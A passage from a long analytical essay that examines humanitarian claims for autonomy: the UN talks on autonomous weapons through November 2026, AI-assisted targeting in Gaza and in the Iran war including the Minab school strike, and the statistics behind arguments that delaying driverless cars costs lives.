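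A second US statement, *Review of potential military applications of related technologies* (2020), proposed that the group catalogue examples of how autonomy could reduce risks to civilians, using the same five headings as in 2018. Such a catalogue might have helped armies copy good practice, but it would have been a poor test of the promise because it would have left out failures, such as a Patriot battery killing two British airmen in 2003.

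The delegation also opposed a treaty on the grounds that existing law was sufficient and that rapid technical change could make new rules obsolete. It recommended rigorous testing and legal reviews, and suggested that states share good practices from those reviews where security and commercial secrecy allowed. Published test results would have supplied some of the evidence missing from the 2018 paper, but the secrecy exception would probably have covered the most useful results.

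### "A moral imperative"

In January 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel appointed to advise the US government and led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, discussed its draft report. According to Dastin and Dave (2021), in *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*, the commission's vice chairman, former deputy secretary of defense Robert Work, said that autonomous weapons were expected to make fewer mistakes in battle than people do. He called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis".

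Work called the claim a hypothesis, and so admitted that nobody had yet established it. His argument is a reasonable objection to a ban on development, which would prevent the research. It is a weaker objection to Heyns's moratorium, which was temporary, and it hardly applies to a rule that lets engineers test the weapons but bars armies from using any that haven't passed.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence opposed a global prohibition of autonomous weapons. The commissioners expected "substantial military and even humanitarian benefit" from weapons that were properly designed, tested and used. They trusted the Department of Defense's existing procedures to ensure that American weapons met those conditions.

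The commissioners had much less confidence in other countries, and found little evidence that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures. This is a problem for the humanitarian case, because without a treaty careless armies can use autonomous weapons as freely as careful ones, and the effect on civilians depends on both. The commissioners answered that a treaty would not restrain the careless armies, because nobody can currently verify what a weapon's software does. They recommended research into verification, common standards among allies, and a public commitment that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. They also warned that unchecked use of autonomous weapons around the world could accidentally escalate conflicts.

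Dastin and Dave reported that the commission thought a treaty would be against American interests and hard to enforce. Both objections would apply even if autonomous weapons were no better than soldiers at sparing civilians. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition founded in 2013, replied that the commission's focus on competing with China and Russia would encourage arms races.

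### The campaigners' replies

In its 2018 report, Human Rights Watch acknowledged the claimed advantages of autonomous weapons, including speed and freedom from fear and anger, but argued that a machine without emotions also lacks compassion. It said that most people have an innate resistance to killing that a machine could not share. But the army survey that Arkin cited suggests that anger can overcome restraint.

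Human Rights Watch also argued that "pre-programmed algorithms" work badly in complex and unpredictable situations. Like Arkin's thesis, this was a forecast about technology. AI has since become much better at handling unfamiliar situations, so the objection now needs evidence from current systems. Besides accidents, the organisation warned that enemies could hack the weapons or feed them false signals.

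Human Rights Watch's argument from dignity applies however much the technology improves. It wrote that even a machine that protected civilians well could not appreciate the value of the life it took, and would reduce its target to an object. Someone who cares mainly about the number of deaths will reply that a civilian would rather survive a war fought by machines than die with dignity in one fought by people. This disagreement is about values, so casualty figures could not resolve it.

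Human Rights Watch gave this moral argument a legal basis in the Martens Clause, which has been part of the laws of war since 1899. Where no specific treaty applies, the clause protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself or only guides how other rules are interpreted. The United States could also answer that no legal gap exists, because the general rules of humanitarian law already cover every weapon.

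The reply most relevant to regulation concerned the burden of proof. A few states wanted to wait and see what the technology could do. Human Rights Watch argued that the stakes were too high to wait and that scientific uncertainty did not justify delaying a ban. It also rejected limits on where armies could use the weapons, such as the narrow missions Arkin proposed, as an alternative to a ban, arguing that the weapons would spread to forces with little regard for humane treatment.

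Campaigners later asked for less than a complete ban. At the experts' final session in September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt a draft that combined prohibitions with regulations. Many of the systems in the 2018 American paper could remain legal under such an agreement, so the paper's case against a ban is weaker against this draft.

American officials themselves worried about some of the software their government had praised. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that they often focused on subtler dangers than runaway killing machines, such as an intelligence algorithm that mistakes civilians for terrorists or a hospital for a military base. The 2018 paper had proposed using AI to help commanders notice civilians and hospitals, but did not discuss what would happen when the AI was wrong.

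### The outcome in November 2026

In 2023 the CCW's members told the expert group to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This let the experts draft rules without deciding whether they would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and produced successive drafts. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate from the draft. A year later, more than 70 countries supported using it as a basis.

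Procedure had slowed the talks for years. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes how some states had prevented substantial debate, for instance by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure. At the final expert session in 2026, Russia agreed to the rules only on conditions about how outside organisations took part. The Russian delegate said the agreement would be void if such an organisation accused a state of wrongdoing (automatic transcript, United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The expert group still adopted a report by consensus on 4 September.

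The decision on a treaty fell to a conference of all the convention's members, which began in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The United States wanted the experts to spend five more years on a nonbinding instrument. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes a working paper of 4 November in which the United States argued that suitable autonomous functions "reduce the risks to civilians as compared to weapons without such capabilities". As in 2018, the comparison was with less advanced weapons. The United States concluded that hampering responsible innovation would be "contrary to the humanitarian objectives" of the convention.

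In its paper, the United States also gave reasons unrelated to saving lives. It argued that governments could adopt and update nonbinding rules faster, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes because it would apply only to the countries that ratified it. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia likewise held that existing law was sufficient, raised procedural objections, and referred to an earlier paper in which it had asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. Israel also opposed binding rules, as The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reported before the meeting.

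*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the text through the last two days. Løvold publishes with Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed every operative part of the seven countries' proposal as disputed. On Friday, supporters of a treaty gradually gave up the commitment to a binding protocol. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the conference considered a text under which states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, the first had been changed to "elaborate" and the second deleted.

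Under the final agreement, the expert group will draw up an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the members will then decide whether it should be binding. Treaty supporters got a date and a somewhat more definite task than formulating "elements". The United States avoided a commitment to binding rules but got two years of expert work instead of five. Russia can still block a treaty later.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the talks, defended the agreement as a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had hoped for more (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules (ICRC,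 2026).

Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) stated that armies were deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine, and cited reports linking military AI to civilian harm in Iran and Gaza. ABC News, citing activists, reported that armed drones able to strike targets independently had been deployed in a few cases but were not yet widely used.

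### How far the promise explains the delay

The promise influenced the wording of the talks. All the members accepted principle (h), and the United States cited civilian protection as a reason against restrictions in 2018 and again in 2026. The American statements are weaker evidence of influence than similar statements by a road-safety regulator would be, because the American government was both promoting the technology and voting on the rules. It may already have decided to oppose restrictions for military reasons.

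The argument does not seem to have persuaded most other governments. In July 2018, three months after the American paper, Human Rights Watch counted 26 states in favour of a ban and more than 100 that had called for a binding instrument. By the middle of the 2026 conference, according to JURIST, campaigners counted 98 that supported or were open to negotiating one. The two counts may use different criteria, so they do not show that support fell.

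Under the consensus rule, the United States could block negotiations without persuading its opponents. Russia could still have refused the word "negotiate" even if the Americans had abandoned the humanitarian argument and accepted negotiations. The United States also had other reasons to resist, including competition with China and Russia and doubts about verification.

States that want a treaty can negotiate one outside the CCW, so that no single country can block it. A group of governments adopted a convention on cluster munitions this way in 2008, but the United States never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might come sooner than a CCW protocol, but the main military powers probably wouldn't join it. The consensus rule therefore explains much of the delay within the CCW, while military rivalry better explains why those powers might reject binding rules in any forum.

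The humanitarian argument probably helped the United States most by making its opposition to a treaty look consistent with the convention's purpose, which includes protecting civilians. A delegation that promises fewer civilian deaths can present its vote as a service to everyone, rather than as the defense of a national interest such as competing with China. Only internal American records could show whether officials would have accepted a treaty if they had thought the promise was false.

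## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

While diplomats in Geneva debated weapons that choose their own targets, the Israeli and American armed forces adopted decision-support systems, which propose targets to people. Israel used two, Lavender and the Gospel, in the war in Gaza that began in 2023. The United States used another, the Maven Smart System, in its war against Iran in 2026. Neither government has published records showing how well the software worked, so most of the evidence comes from leaks, interviews and outside investigators.

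### From sensor data to an approved strike

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find militants' hideouts in drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Palantir, a data-analysis company, has since turned it into a system for planning whole attacks. The software combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other intelligence into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can request a list of one kind of target, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. The system then suggests which unit should attack, from which direction and with what munitions, and an officer selects the attack by clicking on a screen. After a strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Since late 2024 it has also used large language models, beginning with Anthropic's Claude.

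Fixed sites usually go through a slower review. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains a list of them that analysts have compiled over decades and military lawyers examine. Former military leaders interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If something seems wrong, reviewers can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel.

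Human approval at the end of this process may mean an hour of checking or a single click. People also tend to defer to a machine's conclusions even when their job is to correct them, which is called automation bias. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, considers it a main cause of the USS Vincennes's attack on an Iranian airliner. Arkin blamed the attack partly on people seeing what they expect to see. The ship's combat system had labelled the airliner with the icon of a fighter jet, and the crew fired despite data that contradicted the label.

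### How this differs from the weapon Arkin described

Arkin's robot would attack without further human action, and its ethical governor would block any attack that broke its coded rules. With decision-support systems such as Lavender and Maven, the software proposes attacks and people are supposed to stop the unlawful ones. The record of these systems therefore can't show whether a robot would apply the laws of war better than a soldier.

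The record offers some evidence about two conditions on which Arkin's promise depends. One is that the machine receives correct information, because a robot that relied on false information about a building could obey all its rules and still destroy a school. The other is that commanders use better technology to spare civilians rather than to attack more often. The record is even more directly relevant to the American claim in the UN talks that AI would make commanders more aware of civilians, because that claim was about decision support.

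Crootof reports that Anthropic told the Pentagon that its model Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon responded by labelling the product a supply chain risk. She finds the warning credible because military contractors normally gain by exaggerating what their products can do.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The fullest account of Israel's AI targeting systems comes from Yuval Abraham, a journalist writing for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and had what Common Dreams calls "first-hand involvement" with AI-generated targets. Lavender marks people as targets, while the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings. An earlier +972 investigation reported that the Gospel produced targets "almost automatically", according to The Conversation.

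The army designed Lavender to identify every suspected member of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and officers told +972 Magazine that the army relied on it almost completely. A third system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a marked person went home, where family members were often present.

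Abraham's sources said that the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90% of them correct, and then approved wide use of the lists. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700. "Correct" meant only that the person belonged to an armed group, which does not by itself make an attack lawful.

One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, according to a passage reprinted in Longreads (2024). At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. The check might catch a woman the software had marked by mistake but would miss a man with no connection to Hamas.

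The officers also described how many civilians the army would accept killing. In the early weeks the limit was 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and for some senior commanders the army approved attacks that it expected to kill more than 100. People set these limits, so a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have changed them. Because Lavender marked thousands of junior militants, the army had many more occasions to apply them.

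The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes its statement that its "information systems are merely tools for analysts". The military also said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The officers were describing practice in a particular period, while the military was mostly describing its rules, so the two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Logs of how long analysts spent on each name would help show whether practice matched the rules, but the military has not released any.

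### Thirteen thousand targets

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to a White House count reported by Klare. Counts for the opening days differ widely. Natali Gbele, a researcher in international law, gives nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gives about 5,000 in 96 hours, of which Grok, a language model made by xAI, reportedly generated 2,000.

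Officials promoted the software mainly for its speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools let American leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". He added that humans would always make the final decision about what to shoot. He did not promise fewer civilian deaths in either statement, although "smarter decisions" might imply fewer.

### The strike on the school in Minab

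On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school was next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been part of that base. By 2026 the school had its own entrance and new walls, both visible in satellite images.

Sources disagree on the death toll. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children. The Associated Press reported that Iranian state media put the total at 168 (*UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*), but KEYT, an American television station, reported the state media count as 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in total. Iran's ambassador to the UN said at least 175 people died (The Independent,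 2026, *Old intelligence and AI?*).

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike on the school. On 11 March, the New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible, and sources confirmed this to The Washington Post (2026). Central Command had taken the coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose outdated records listed the school as a military site.

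Later reports suggest that people inside the system knew the records were unreliable. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former analyst at the agency who said in a documentary that its rules required staff to recheck fully prepared targets every three to five years, but that many files had gone longer without review. He said analysts had warned their superiors and that the agency's leaders considered the level of upkeep acceptable. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for preparing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

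The UN mission issued the most detailed official findings in September. Its experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the compound next door. They found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Kyle Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), on the anti-war news site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission as calling the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and attributing recklessness to the United States. The White House dismissed the mission's parent body, the Human Rights Council, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

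Neither response gave a different account of the strike. Cooper had told Congress in May that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but the government has not directly accepted responsibility. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, and an official told reporters that the command needed more time because the failures went back years. The Pentagon had not published the findings by 23 October, when EconoTimes reported on the inquiry in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

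### Was AI to blame?

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people. They say analysts missed the changes in the satellite images and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Officials likewise told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. The retired general David Petraeus believes that AI helped with the targeting but that a person made the final decision.

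The outdated record is the best-supported part of the story, and people were responsible for updating it. It is still unclear how the record led to an attack. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the site was added to an AI-generated list without enough human supervision, though he also calls AI's role unclear. Albergotti's sources think the compound was probably on the older list that people had compiled. Both accounts could be true if Maven drew its suggestions from that older list.

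Woodcock and Dorsey think it is a mistake to ask only whether AI misidentified the school. They argue that the software turned bad information into attacks faster, and on a larger scale, than people could verify it. They defend "friction", the slow steps that let someone doubt a target and check it again. Gbele argues that the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target should extend to the software that supplies the information. She notes that journalists identified the school from open sources, so a check was feasible.

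Speed is a less convincing explanation for the Minab strike than for strikes later in the war. The United States chose when to attack, and the school was a fixed site beside a known base, so planners could have checked it weeks earlier. The number of targets is a more plausible explanation, because a team that must prepare thousands of them for the opening days has less time for each one, however early it starts. Only the Pentagon's records could show how much time anyone spent on the Minab target.

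Crootof blames the Pentagon's leaders. Under a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, the Pentagon hired about 166 people for the work and was instructed to use AI to lower the risk. She writes that the department dropped the policies and eliminated the posts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification had caused half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. The Pentagon thus knew that this kind of mistake was common.

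Her article does not show that those people would have reviewed this site, but her explanation fits well with the others. Old records are more dangerous when planners have many targets to prepare, and a specialist whose job is to look for schools is one of the few people likely to notice the error. The Afghan study is also a reason not to assume that human-only targeting was good. American forces killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians, seven of them children, in a strike in 2021.

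### Could more AI have prevented it?

Some people draw the opposite lesson from Minab and want more software. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this error, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. The school appeared in Iranian business listings. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

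The technical part of this argument is strong, because matching coordinates against a map or a list of schools is much easier than telling a fighter from a civilian. The military seems to agree. After the strike, Central Command and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven so that it could flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts tell civilian buildings from military ones, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a person has to act on each flag.

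CNN's account of the ignored warnings is the main reason for doubt. If officials had already bypassed alerts about old intelligence, they might have bypassed one more. A flag that named a school would be harder to dismiss than a general notice about the age of a file, but somebody would still need the time and authority to remove the target. As an illustration, if software flagged one in ten of 13,000 targets, people would have to investigate 1,300 sites, the kind of work the civilian-harm staff could have done. A rule that blocked any flagged target until a named officer had cleared it would make the alerts harder to ignore, but it would also slow targeting.

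### Fewer mistakes per strike, more deaths in total

Maven could make each strike more accurate and still increase civilian deaths by leading to more strikes, as with the guided bombs in the 2018 American paper. The figures below are invented and assume that each strike on a wrong target kills ten civilians.

| | People alone | People with software |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes per week | 100 | 1,000 |
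| Share that hit a wrong target | 5% | 2% |
| Strikes on wrong targets | 5 | 20 |
| Civilians killed | 50 | 200 |

The software cuts the error rate by more than half, but four times as many civilians die each week. At these rates, the army could carry out 2.5 times as many strikes before weekly civilian deaths exceeded their previous level.

The result changes if the army has a fixed list of 1,000 targets and will attack all of them with or without the software. People working without it would finish the list in ten weeks and kill 500 civilians, while people using it would finish in one week and kill 200. Defenders of the technology could add that a faster campaign may end the war sooner. The comparison therefore depends mainly on whether the software adds targets or helps an army get through the same ones with fewer mistakes.

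AI-assisted targeting apparently added targets in Gaza, since Lavender marked thousands of junior militants. Whether it did so in Iran is unknown. *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (Lieber Institute, 2026), by the lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, argues that AI expands the range of people and objects that armies treat as targets. It cites reports of about 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran as a reason to doubt claims of precision. The number is a reason for concern, but it can't show what the software contributed, because Israel was also bombing Iran and nobody knows how many civilians would have died in a war of the same size without Maven.

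### What a fair comparison would require

Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then. The figures also compare software alone with people alone, whereas the armed forces use the two together.

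To compare AI-assisted targeting with human-only targeting, outsiders would need records of each strike that show:

- whether a person or the software first proposed the target, and from what data;
- how old that data was, and how long people spent checking it;
- what kind of target it was, and how many civilian deaths the commander expected and was allowed to accept;
- what independent investigators later found at the site.

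They would also need the proposals that reviewers rejected, because a system that suggests many bad targets may look safe only as long as careful people catch them. And they would have to compare similar strikes, because software that mostly handles radar stations in the desert will have a better record than analysts who mostly handle apartment buildings, even if it is worse at both kinds of target.

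Armies could answer part of the question without fighting a war. They could take old target files, including some for sites that investigators now know to be schools or clinics, and give the same files to teams with and without the software. Some teams would have a day and others an hour. The results would show how many civilian sites each team caught, how many real military targets it wrongly rejected, and whether the software still helped when people were in a hurry. The test would not show whether commanders order more strikes once the software makes them easier, so researchers would still need to count strikes and civilian deaths in real wars.

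## The claim that delaying driverless cars costs lives, and US federal rules

Outsiders can count crashes on public roads far more easily than mistaken airstrikes, and supporters of driverless cars cited figures from the start. They argued that people cause nearly all crashes, that software would make fewer errors, and that every year of delay therefore costs lives. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, told a symposium that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before. "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?" he asked, according to *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), published by the nonprofit research organisation RAND. RAND later tried to calculate the answer.

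### Where the 94% figure came from

The best-known number in the debate, that human error causes 94% of crashes, comes from a single federal survey. From July 2005 to December 2007, researchers listened to police and ambulance radio, drove to crashes before the police had cleared them, inspected the vehicles and interviewed drivers and witnesses. Statisticians then weighted about 5,470 of these crashes to represent some 2.2 million nationwide, according to NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008).

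For each crash, the researchers normally chose one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent. It is often the last failure in a longer chain. According to NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), they assigned it to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the environment, such as an icy road, in another 2%. They could not determine it in the remaining 2%. The agency warned in the same note that the critical reason was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as an assignment of fault.

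A crash from the survey shows why the warning matters. A 26-year-old woman in a pickup truck tried to pass a minivan in heavy rain, on a curving highway that narrowed from four lanes to three. Her rear tyres had almost no tread left. The truck slid, hit a concrete barrier and bounced off it into the minivan. NHTSA used the crash as an example of a defective vehicle, but the researcher recorded the critical reason as driving too fast for heavy rain, which is a driver error. A driverless truck with the same tyres might also have slid, unless its software had kept it to a lower speed.

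The method also made vehicle faults hard to find. Researchers inspected the cars only from the outside, so they mostly noticed problems with tyres and brakes, and NHTSA acknowledged that they might have missed internal problems.

### How officials dropped the warning

In January 2016, Rosekind told reporters at the Washington Auto Show that a human mistake was the critical factor in 94% of fatal crashes, according to FleetOwner's *The 94% number* (2016). The survey behind that figure did not support this claim, because few of the crashes it covered were fatal. *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (Singh, 2008) reports that, after weighting, someone died in about 2% of the crashes and nobody was hurt in 21%.

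NHTSA's website later stated that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error". It called this the "critical and tragic fact" behind automated vehicles' potential to save lives, according to Visual Expert, a website about human error in accidents. The historian Dan Albert quotes Elaine Chao, the transportation secretary from 2017 to 2021, as saying that "94 percent of traffic accidents involve driver error" when she introduced a policy to encourage driverless cars. Her wording was more careful than NHTSA's, because an error can be involved in a crash without being the whole cause.

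Road-safety campaigners objected to the figure for years. In Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020), Leah Shahum of the Vision Zero Network said that it kept communities from adopting better policies and road designs. The most prominent critic was Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport disasters. TTNews' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading* reports that she told the Associated Press in January 2022 that NHTSA's use of the number was "dangerous" because it relieved everyone except drivers of responsibility. NHTSA removed the number within days. In Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), Homendy described driverless-car companies as having used it to say, "It's all human error! Our car will just fix it."

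Driverless cars could still save many lives even if Homendy's objection is right. A crash can have several causes, and a better driver may avoid one that a badly designed road helped cause. But the survey recorded what people did wrong, and estimating the benefit of automation also requires working out what software would have done in the same situations.

### A third of crashes, or nearly three-quarters

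The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, tried this with the same survey. In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) sorted drivers' mistakes into five groups: failing to notice a hazard, misjudging what others would do, choosing to drive dangerously, controlling the car badly, and being drunk, ill or asleep.

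They then imagined that every vehicle on the road was self-driving, saw better than people and never became incapacitated, but otherwise made the same mistakes. Such vehicles would prevent the 23% of crashes that involved only a failure to notice something and the 10% that involved an incapacitated driver. The other 67% could still happen. Dangerous choices such as speeding played a part in 41% of all crashes.

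Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a consortium of self-driving companies and researchers, rejected the assumption that automation would prevent only those two kinds of crash. It said 72% of crashes were avoidable, according to Reuters' *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows* (2020). Companies said they were also programming their cars to avoid more complex errors, as Insurance Journal's *Autonomous Car Makers at Odds With Insurance Industry Study* (2020) reported.

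The two sides disagree less than their numbers make it seem. IIHS explained in *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) that self-driving cars could prevent more than a third of crashes if designers put safety ahead of speed and convenience. A company can make its cars obey every speed limit, so a third is probably too low for a cautious design. But passengers may dislike a slow car, which would give companies a reason to make it faster.

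Both estimates also leave out crashes that software might cause, and both count crashes, although the political argument was about deaths. Incapacitated drivers appeared in 10% of the survey's crashes, but RAND's researchers cite federal figures in which alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. The survey also did not cover the hours between midnight and 6 a.m. Automation might therefore prevent a larger share of deaths than of crashes. Waymo's record on public roads is now better evidence than either estimate.

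### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by RAND's Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, addressed Rosekind's question by calculating how many lives different policies would save in 500 possible futures. One policy let consumers use driverless cars once these were 10% safer than the average human driver. The others delayed their use until they were 75% or 90% safer. Over the long term, waiting never saved more lives than early release, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

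RAND illustrated the result with two of these futures.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars cover 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A simplified version of the arithmetic shows where the lives come from. If D people would otherwise die on the roads in a year, driverless cars cover a share s of the miles, and they are safer by a fraction g, then

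lives saved in that year ≈ D × s × g.

If D is 40,000, the cars save 200 people a year when they cover 5% of the miles and are 10% safer, and 28,800 when they cover 80% and are 90% safer. The first cars on the market hardly affect the total. Early release saves so many people in RAND's example because the cars start to improve and spread 20 years sooner.

### The assumption behind the result

The crucial assumption is that cars must be in wide use before they can become very safe. Kalra and Groves reason that the software learns from driving, so a large fleet on many kinds of road will improve faster than a small test fleet. They found that waiting would cause few or no extra deaths if the cars could improve quickly without wide release, but they considered such improvement implausible.

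The argument that delay leads to more deaths was sensible in 2017, but companies have options between general sale and waiting. They can run a few hundred robotaxis in one city, practise rare situations in simulation, and expand as the results come in. If a regulator's caution delays general sale by two years instead of 20, far fewer people die because of the delay.

Even in RAND's example, learning explains only part of the gap in lives saved. In the early-release scenario, the cars become nearly perfect in 2035, just five years earlier than in the late-release scenario. After 2040 the cars are about equally safe in both scenarios, and early release saves more lives only because more drivers have already switched to driverless cars.

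Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, list other inputs that matter: how much people will drive, how much safer ordinary cars will become, how quickly buyers will switch, whether owners can upgrade old cars, and whether automation will encourage extra travel. Extra travel could cancel a small safety gain. If all cars were 10% safer per mile but people travelled 12% further, deaths would rise slightly, because 0.90 × 1.12 is just over 1.

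Kalra and Groves say that the model does not predict any of these things. Users enter their own guesses and see what follows. The 500 futures show that the conclusion holds across a wide range of assumptions, but they are not 500 pieces of evidence for it. The example has the cars arriving in 2020, but nobody could buy one that year.

Kalra was also more cautious than people who quote only the lives saved. She warned that a backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry, and she thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The report also recommended a "middle ground", and Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) reproduces the passage.

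RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president and co-founder of Nuro, a self-driving company, and had worked on Google's driverless cars. It said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the work. The connection is relevant, but readers can test the model themselves by changing its inputs.

### Are fewer deaths enough?

The early-release standard is fairly easy to meet because it compares driverless cars with the average human driver, and drunk drivers make that average worse. A car 10% safer than average may still crash more often than a sober driver.

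Driverless cars could also reduce total deaths while changing who dies. For instance, they might save many passengers but hit more pedestrians than human drivers do. Philip Koopman and William Widen, an engineer and a lawyer who write about automated vehicle safety, argue that fewer deaths overall is only one of several conditions the cars should meet. They also want companies to avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people and using software that drives negligently.

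In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a comparison with a company testing a cancer drug, which can't escape the rules for trials by pointing out that people would die of cancer anyway. He finds both this argument and the case for saving lives compelling, and expects the policy question to be hard. The comparison is useful because drug regulators accept some harm to patients in return for a larger benefit, but ask for the evidence first. That evidence is difficult to collect for driverless cars.

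### How many miles would prove a car safe?

In RAND's 2016 report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock examined how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013, the US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, or about one every 92 million miles.

Start with the best possible test, in which nobody dies. Let p be the human death rate per mile. If the cars were exactly as deadly as people, the chance of driving n miles without a death would be

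(1 − p)ⁿ.

To be 95% confident that the cars are no worse than people, a tester needs this chance to be 5% or less. Solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when p is tiny, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The two minus signs cancel, which leaves

n ≈ 3 / p.

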